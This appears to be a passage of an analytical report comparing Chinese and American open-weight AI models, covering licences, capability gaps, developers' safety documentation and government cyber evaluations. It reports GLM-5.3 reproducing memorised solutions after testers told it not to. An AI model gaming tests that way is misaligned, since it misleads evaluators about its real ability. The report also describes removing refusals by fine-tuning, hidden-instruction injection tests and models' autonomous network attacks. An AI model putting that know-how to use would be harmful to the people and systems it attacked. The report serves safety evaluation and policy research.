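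The two countries' release practices differ, but they differed less at the end of 2025. Alibaba's newest flagship was then the closed Qwen3-Max, and Meta's was the open Llama 4. Since then, Alibaba has released an open flagship and Meta a closed one. Much of the apparent widening of the national divide in 2026 comes from these two companies' decisions.

Differences in capability rank also complicate the comparison. According to The Decoder, every model at the top of Epoch's capability ranking from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. By that measure, no Chinese developer had yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of the world's most capable model, a decision OpenAI or Anthropic faces with each launch. A Chinese company in that position might keep its model closed, as those two do. But trailing the leaders may not fully explain openness either, because Alibaba kept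 its Max models closed while it was behind.

### Five companies that changed course

Baidu made the sharpest shift from closed to open when it released Ernie 4.5. It uploaded practically no models to Hugging Face in 2024 and more than a hundred in 2025, according to picklee's *Hugging Face State of Open Source Spring 2026*, a Korean summary of Hugging Face's report. Meinhardt and colleagues write only that Baidu opened "some of its flagship models", and the upload count doesn't show that it opened all of them.

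ByteDance best shows why upload counts are an unreliable measure of openness. It and Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, increased their public releases eight- or ninefold in the same period, but ByteDance kept its flagship Doubao models closed.

Z.ai also moved from closed to open. In 2024, under its earlier name, Zhipu, it offered its strongest models only through an API. Epoch labels GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, released between September 2025 and February 2026, as open without restrictions, and Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

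Alibaba alternated between publishing weights and keeping them closed. It built its reputation among developers on downloadable Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, which had about a trillion parameters, only through its API. In April 2026 it did the same with Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and shut the free tier of its coding tool on the same day, according to the website of Digital Applied, a digital marketing agency. Smaller Qwen3.6 models stayed downloadable, so at that point Alibaba, much like Google, kept its top model closed and released smaller ones openly.

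Three months later Moonshot announced K3 and promised to release the weights. Alibaba responded within days by previewing Qwen 3.8 and promising to release its weights too, which The Decoder thought was probably meant in part to disrupt K3's momentum. The files are now available on Qwen's Hugging Face page, and Qwen3.8-Max is the first Max-class model whose weights Alibaba has published. Alibaba seems to have released them more because of a rival's launch than because of any change in policy, although nobody outside the company can be sure.

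Meta moved the other way. It released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, but a year later it offered its next flagship, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model. Meta resumed releasing open weights with Muse Glimmer in August 2026, but kept its flagship closed.

OpenAI has moved only a little toward open weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed a promised open model, saying it needed more safety tests. The postponement came the day after Moonshot released Kimi K2, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, just over three weeks later, on August 5. Two days after that it released its flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model. Meinhardt and colleagues see Chinese competition behind the decision to publish gpt-oss.

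Most of these turns followed a change in the company's position against its competitors, which fits the commercial explanation of release practice.

### What the licences allow

Chinese licences became looser for most of 2025. By the end of the year, most leading Chinese models came with standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let almost anyone use, change and redistribute the files. Licences for the largest models have since become stricter.

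Moonshot has tightened its licence terms. In July 2025 it published Kimi K2 under an MIT licence, with the added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A year later it released K3 under its own licence, which keeps a naming rule and adds a stricter condition. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 consecutive months. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the exemptions, which cover products that merely contain the model and services that only pass requests on to another host. K3.1 Pro has the same two conditions.

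Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". A licence that singles out large hosting companies would not meet the usual definition of open source.

Alibaba released the smaller, 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, which it says can run on consumer hardware, under Apache 2.0, and the larger Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the custom licence has the same attribution thresholds as Moonshot's, but a company that sells the model as a service, or builds a coding assistant on it, needs permission only once its revenue passes $50 million a year.

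Both companies are protecting the income from their hosted services. K3's terms did not keep other hosts away. On the day the weights appeared, seven providers were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Like earlier licences, these terms do little to stop a determined attacker.

Developers can also publish a less capable version of a model than the one they sell. The downloadable version of Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, handles only text, while the paid hosted version can also process images. The downloadable version natively accepts about 262,000 tokens at once, and according to 凤凰网科技 users can extend that to about a million. The hosted service offers the longer window as standard and adds other features for business use.

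Moonshot shared more with K3, publishing a 47-page technical report and much of the software needed to run the model. Few developers are as open about their training data. Although open weights have become more common, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

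### How strong the open models are

How often a company publishes weights doesn't show how much it gives away. OpenAI and Moonshot would look the same in a simple count, because both released open-weight models in the summer of 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single score. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, while GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150.0. The open model's score is close to the 141.6 of o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had been selling since January 2025. OpenAI therefore released the weights of a model roughly as capable as one its customers could use six months earlier. The scores have wide margins of error, so the six months is approximate, but the gap to GPT-5 is large.

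Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have usually had no such gap, because their best model has usually been open. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6, almost 11 points above gpt-oss. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later, which scores 158.2, but kept its weights closed. The open weights available from OpenAI that month were therefore far weaker than Moonshot's.

Alibaba's brief period of closure withheld less than it seemed to. Qwen3-Max, its closed flagship of September 2025, has an index score of 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had published in July. The difference is well inside the margin of error. A new closed flagship is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than the developer's open models. The same comparison can't yet be made for Google and Meta, because Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer have no index scores. Their closed flagships,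 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark, score 156.6 and 155.1.

The pattern is the same for size. In almost every month of 2026, the largest open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than any an American lab released, according to baeke.info (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report from the summer. theCUBE Research adds that the largest American releases stayed under 130 billion parameters in five of the first seven months, while China's monthly maximum ranged from about 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. Parameter count is a crude guide to ability, but it does show which developers were willing to release expensive models.

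Epoch also estimates that open models as a group have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. The small rise may mean that closed developers have pulled further ahead, or it may only reflect the different periods.

A gap in points doesn't convert reliably into a gap in months. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so an open model 8 points behind might seem eight months behind. But the estimate for Kimi K2.6 depends on which model it is compared with. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score five months earlier, in November 2025, while GPT-5 had come within 2 points of it eight months earlier, in August 2025. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a model that lands just after a jump looks closer than one that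 lands just before it.

*How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds a similar result. For each open model, it finds the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. That lag doesn't measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model of June 2026, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the same index against GLM-5.2's 51.

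Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's figure, four months would become nearly eight. Private tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often use outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and those companies' copies may perform worse than the original.

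The lag also depends on the skill. On hacking it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. That is about the top of the range UK AISI gives. This lag matters more for catastrophic risk than the overall four months, although an average across hacking tests can hide a particular attack at which an open model is just as good as a closed one.

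Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag dates from May, before the release of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. K3 ranked third on the widely used Artificial Analysis index at its release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro solves 65.7 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot ran those tests itself, and companies choose which results to advertise. Independent tests may show the same lag as in May or a much shorter one.

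The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch has estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two gaps overlap because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but a closed Chinese flagship like Qwen3-Max counts as a Chinese model in one comparison and not as an open model in the other.

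### Who downloads them

Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in use, though the size of the lead depends heavily on how use is counted. Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 17.1 percent between August 2024 and August 2025, and the American share at 15.8 percent. Stanford researchers repeated these figures and made them well known. The figures include only models created within the previous year that had at least 200 downloads in total, with one download counted per user per day.

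Individual users without an affiliation had the largest share of downloads, 33.8 percent, ahead of both the United States and China. International or online groups had 23.8 percent. Many of these people repackage somebody else's model so that it runs on a smaller machine. The national totals can change a lot depending on whether a repackaged DeepSeek model counts for DeepSeek or for the person who repackaged it. This is probably part of why another count of 2025 downloads, in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, has China at 44.2 percent and the United States at 27.9 percent.

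Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year. A later report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models built on Qwen, 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. In March, Luong had put the Qwen figure at just over 100,000. Google, the next largest source, has 82,506. So Qwen led by a wide margin in new models built by other people, even though Alibaba kept its Max class closed until August. Most of that popularity must come from Qwen's smaller models.

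Chinese official media prefer to measure usage on OpenRouter. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese models had been the most used there for 29 weeks in a row by mid-November. Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter as a source and rejected it, because its users are a limited group and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to access elsewhere. OpenRouter does not count requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

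Counts of models used in scientific papers are harder to inflate. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used rather than just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0 percent used an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for 22.0 percent, Llama for 8.6 percent and gpt-oss for 0.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT models were still ahead at 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023.

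The growth is uneven across countries. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Other open models were used in 15.0 percent of papers with a Chinese institution and 18.5 percent of papers with no visible link to China.

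## What testing and safeguards developers report for their open models

American developers documented more safety work on their 2025 open models than Chinese developers did, but much of the difference consists of short passages about training data. OpenAI was the only developer in either country to report what its model could do after someone deliberately removed its safeguards.

Developers describe their models in model cards and technical reports. A model card summarises the model's purpose, test scores and known weaknesses. A technical report is usually longer and concentrates on how the developer trained the model. Developers decide what to include in both, so a company may have done more than it describes, or may describe a measure that achieved little.

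### What the reports of 2025 mention

Casper and colleagues searched these documents for ten widely used language models. They ranked organisations by their downloads on Hugging Face as of October 15, 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took the most downloaded model from each. They looked for five techniques that can still matter after somebody else has the weights:

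- safety-related data curation, which means choosing or filtering training data so that the model doesn't learn harmful things;
- tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards harder to remove later;
- tampering evaluations;
- staged deployment;
- provenance tools, such as hidden marks in the weights that let an investigator recognise a copy or an altered version.

They then recorded how much each developer had written, from nothing to a dedicated section or paper. The developers mentioned only two of the five techniques.

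| Developer and model | Country | Safety-related data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | United States | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | United States | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-Nano | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| Google, Gemma 3 | United States | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
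| Alibaba, Qwen3 | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek, R1 | China | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | China | No mention | No mention |
| GSAI-ML, Llada-8B | China | No mention | No mention |
| LG, EXAONE-Deep | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

All five American developers and one of the four Chinese developers mention data curation. Only one developer, an American one, reports a tampering evaluation. None of the nine mentions tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance tools.

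Casper and colleagues warn against using the table to score developers. "No mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing, and the researchers did not judge whether the measures worked. They also left out safety methods that apply equally to closed models, such as ordinary refusal training. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 extensively to refuse dangerous requests and described that training in detail, its row would be the same.

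The safeguards in the American entries may also be weaker than they appear. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length descriptions concern safety training late in the process rather than removing hazardous material at the start. Late training mostly teaches a model to refuse, and refusals are the easiest safeguard for attackers to remove.

If the six mentions of data curation had been distributed at random among the nine American and Chinese developers, all five American developers would have received one about one time in 21. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two groups differ in more than nationality. The five American developers are large companies. Among the four Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai were start-ups in 2025, and GSAI-ML is a research group at Renmin University in Beijing. Alibaba is the only large, long-established company of the four,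 and the only one that mentions data curation. LG is also a very large company but doesn't mention data curation, so size doesn't explain everything either.

The selection rule also left two important developers out of the table: Meta, which had released Llama 4 that April, and Moonshot. Casper and colleagues separately examined image and video generators, none of them American, that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Alibaba and the German company Black Forest Labs each wrote one to three sentences on data curation, while China's Tencent, Britain's Stability AI and Israel's Lightricks wrote nothing about it.

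Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for so many gaps. Developers may not use the techniques, they may use them without saying so, or the techniques may not be good enough yet. The third reason fits tamper-resistant training well, because independent testers have undone even the best methods with a modest amount of further training. It doesn't fit tampering evaluations, because OpenAI ran one in the summer of 2025 with methods it already used to train its other models, and other developers that train reasoning models have comparable tools.

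### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after the delay for safety tests, it described an experiment that no other developer in the survey had reported.

Before Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), developers had mostly estimated the danger of an open model by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. The paper gives Google's first Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Such tests leave the refusals in place, but an attacker can remove them, so the researchers acted as attackers themselves.

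OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled group with the right equipment, relevant data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model further, partly to stop it refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell close to zero, with little loss of general ability. They also trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI released neither copy.

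The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 because the company had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. To see what attackers could already download, the researchers also tested three open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

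#### Biology

The biology tests covered practical knowledge that is rarely published, errors in laboratory procedures, and long questions about the stages of a biological attack. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and scored lower on the others. It was also worse than human experts at correcting faulty procedures.

Its lead over the Chinese open models was mostly small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how, slightly ahead of R1-0528 on errors in published procedures, and within the margin of error of all three on the long questions. It clearly beat them only on a new test built from procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. The unmodified gpt-oss also beat them on that test.

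SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. If R1-0528 had still been the best open model, gpt-oss would have moved the open frontier forward a little. But Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 while OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore based its conclusion that the release would add little biological risk partly on two Chinese models that were only weeks old.

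#### Hacking

The researchers tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. They also used five simulated computer networks that require an attacker to chain several steps together. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The extra training improved the score on the hardest challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, got through any of the networks unaided.

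The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. This explains why extra hacking practice helped so little. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks of this kind, so the same experiment on an open model from 2026 could end differently.

#### Whether filtering the training data helped

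OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material before training gpt-oss and roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related collections. To test whether this worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. After they removed refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology, so reducing the biology data had made no substantial difference.

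This weakens the main difference between American and Chinese developers in the survey. The data curation described in a model card may not have made the model any safer. Casper and colleagues point to other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and they suspect that the details of the method matter. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, so a reader can't tell which kind of filtering took place. Even after good filtering, a model can answer questions on a subject it never learned about if a user or a search tool supplies the relevant documents.

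#### Limits and outside review

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why gpt-oss may be more capable than their tests showed. Their specialised training data was limited, they gave the model fairly simple tools, and they did not try adding back the material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, rather than attacks themselves. They did not test self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

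Wallace and colleagues did not modify the Chinese models either, or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk. But the study can't show what R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking could do in the worst case. Wallace and colleagues warn, as Bengio and colleagues do, that small increases in risk can add up.

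OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined the other three urgent ones, including one to use stronger tools in all the tests. Stronger tools might have raised the model's scores, but the company expected little gain.

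The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. Except for SecureBio, which ran its own tests, they could check the reasoning more easily than the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the modified model had not reached the High capability threshold. Outsiders could see and challenge what OpenAI had tested, but they could not have stopped the release.

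### What Meta reports for its open models of 2026

Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026 with a model card that has more information about catastrophic risk than most in the survey, but less than OpenAI's. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its stronger closed model, Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the company's preparedness team rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, hacking and loss of control.

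Meta directly tested Glimmer only for chemical and biological risk. It gave Glimmer the same hacking and loss-of-control ratings as Muse Spark 1.0 because Glimmer is broadly weaker. That inference is reasonable if both models run under the same conditions, but Muse Spark ran on Meta's servers, while Glimmer can run anywhere. Meta's safety framework did not require an assessment. It covers only "Frontier AI", and Meta did not put Glimmer in that category because Muse Spark was generally more capable. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, as a precaution.

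On the biology and chemistry tests, Meta compared Glimmer with two models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and with the much larger Kimi K3. Glimmer scored roughly in line with Gemma and Qwen, and Kimi K3 scored highest on all six tests. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, Kimi K3 scored 48.0 percent, against 43.5 for Gemma, 37.0 for Glimmer and 33.7 for Qwen. Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible because larger open models were already stronger.

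OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, also by pointing to Chinese models. The argument works only if a more capable open model already exists, so the developer of the strongest open model cannot use it, and in 2026 that developer has usually been Chinese. Thorough testing therefore matters more for Kimi K3 than for Meta's Muse Glimmer, even though Muse Glimmer is easier to run.

Meta describes no tampering evaluation for Glimmer. The model's protections come from safety training, which rewards it for refusing harmful requests and handling private information carefully. The model card describes no removal of hazardous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues' survey might still have counted Glimmer as a model with safety-related data curation, because Meta used "curated examples" of safe behaviour, but a stricter definition would exclude it.

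The card also contains a rare direct comparison of American and Chinese models, though it covers everyday harms rather than catastrophic ones. In one test, Meta hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read during a task. The attacks succeeded 28.4 percent of the time against Glimmer, 25.6 percent against Gemma and 40.3 percent against Qwen. In a test of whether the models respected people's privacy, Qwen again did worst and Gemma best. Meta ran both tests itself, and Gemma and Qwen are competitors' products.

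#### Muse Spark Open

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much stronger open model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, more than six times that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It is not Meta's flagship, and the company had just launched Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

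Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported that Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 to which Meta added safety training suited to use outside its own hosted controls. Meta used this training to try to make up for the missing hosted safeguards, but only a tampering evaluation would show how much the model could do once someone had removed it.

Meta had already assessed the closed Muse Spark in detail, but the conclusions don't carry over to open-weight releases. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own service, where hosted safeguards apply.

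Meta's timing looks more like a staged release than anything in the 2025 survey. When Glimmer came out on August 10, Muse Spark 1.2 was already Meta's closed flagship, as Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) noted. That day, Zuckerberg promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta published them 66 days later, on October 15, whereas Kimi K3's weights appeared 11 days after its announcement. The length of the wait doesn't show whether Meta used it to watch for misuse or to earn money from the model.

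### What Chinese developers report

Alibaba has reported more than the other Chinese developers in the survey, but still not much. Its description of data curation for Qwen3 is one to three sentences long, as is Google's for Gemma 3. On this evidence, Google is closer to Alibaba than to IBM in how much it reports.

DeepSeek and Z.ai have no entries. This is more notable for Z.ai, because it later helped write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for the kind of worst-case judgement that OpenAI attempted with gpt-oss. Yet Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, though it was more careful with GLM-5.3. Helping to write a good procedure doesn't show that a company follows it, and publishing engineering details, as Moonshot did in its technical report on Kimi K3, doesn't show that a company is open about risk.

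Some of the published evidence about dangerous knowledge in Chinese models comes from American competitors. OpenAI and Meta between them have reported biology results for R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking, Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K3, but neither company reports training away a model's safeguards before testing it. Government institutes and independent groups have also tested Chinese models, and their results are a better guide to how dangerous a model is than the length of its documentation.

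This evidence supports only a limited claim about countries. For 2025 models, the American documents were better on average, and the best was far better than any Chinese one. But some American companies wrote only a few sentences, and the best document came from OpenAI, the only developer in the survey from either country to report a tampering evaluation.

### Companion filter models

Some developers publish a separate, usually small, model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues call these models meaningful contributions but leave them out of their table because anyone can switch them off.

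A filter model first checks whether a user's request is harmful. If it is, the software returns a refusal without passing the request to the main model. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, which the filter checks before the user sees it. The filter can catch a dangerous answer even if a clever prompt got the main model to write one.

A company that builds a customer service chatbot on Qwen has good reason to use Qwen3Guard, because the chatbot's replies could embarrass the company, but someone who wants help with an attack can run Qwen without Qwen3Guard.

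This also affects how to read developers' test results. When Meta tested Muse Glimmer for common uses, it ran the model with filters on requests and answers. Those results show what a careful business can expect, but they are of little use for judging the model that a misuser would run.

Some hosts try to control a model with standing instructions, which are an even weaker barrier. OpenAI found that its open models resisted known tricks for getting past refusals as well as o4-mini did, but were generally worse at following a host's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-120b resisted the user's attempts in 78 percent of cases and o4-mini in 92 percent. OpenAI warned that instructions might therefore be a weaker safeguard for gpt-oss than for its closed model, but added that businesses could train gpt-oss further to resist the attacks they encounter.

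### Limits on use in licences

Developers can also set rules for how people use a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which does not forbid particular uses, and added a separate usage policy. Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, its first release under Apache 2.0. Meta's earlier Llama licences were more restrictive, but the alleged military use of Llama in China suggests that the restrictions made little difference.

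The stricter licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max mainly protect revenue, so a criminal who runs either model privately and sells nothing wouldn't trigger their revenue conditions.

To enforce a rule on how people use its model, a developer would have to detect a violation on a computer it can't monitor, identify the person responsible, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. Provenance tools could help by showing which model someone had used, but no developer in the survey mentions any, and Casper and colleagues report that common changes to a model can make current identifying marks undetectable. Prohibitions on use therefore work best on companies with a reputation and assets to lose.

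Licences can also hinder safety research. Casper and colleagues say that some major developers of open models do not consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A university researcher is likely to obey restrictive licence terms, but an attacker has no reason to, so such terms would leave the public knowing less about the model's dangers without making it any harder to misuse.

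## What government and independent tests found in the released models

By late 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight models could carry out much of a serious cyberattack on their own, and outside testers placed them only a few months behind the best closed American models. Publishing them has probably added more risk than American open releases have, because the Chinese models were stronger. But no tester has shown that a Chinese open model is more dangerous than an American open model of the same ability. The testers' evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support an estimate.

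### How far open models trail at hacking

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models.

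CAISI uses a method from school testing to estimate how many months a model trails American models. It works out how hard each task is from which models solved it, places every model on one scale, and finds the American model that reached the same point earlier. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months old. The eight-month figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and some of them were private.

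Z.ai also rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

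GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, where it was about level with Opus 4.6 but well behind newer closed models. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tries to turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent of the available marks, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar result with its own tasks. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

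UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The estimate of four to seven months combines both kinds of test. UK AISI gives the network test less weight because it has only a few such tests, and because a model that stalls may have either failed to break into the next machine or lost track of a long plan.

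UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. On the same network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own once someone had given it a way in. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

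On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 passed that limit in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. It built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On a harder private test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of 100 tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with a second known one into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, eight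 hours of model time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so its findings need support from groups with less at stake. Two other evaluators provide some. CAISI's September assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking. The security firm Irregular called GLM-5.3's performance the strongest it had recorded from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, a model from April, but not the newest American models.

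Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers published solutions can score well on a public benchmark without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. ExploitBench is public, so memorisation could have inflated the results of both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

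Testers also disagree about GLM-5.3's lag. CAISI puts it at around four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test covered | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
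| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
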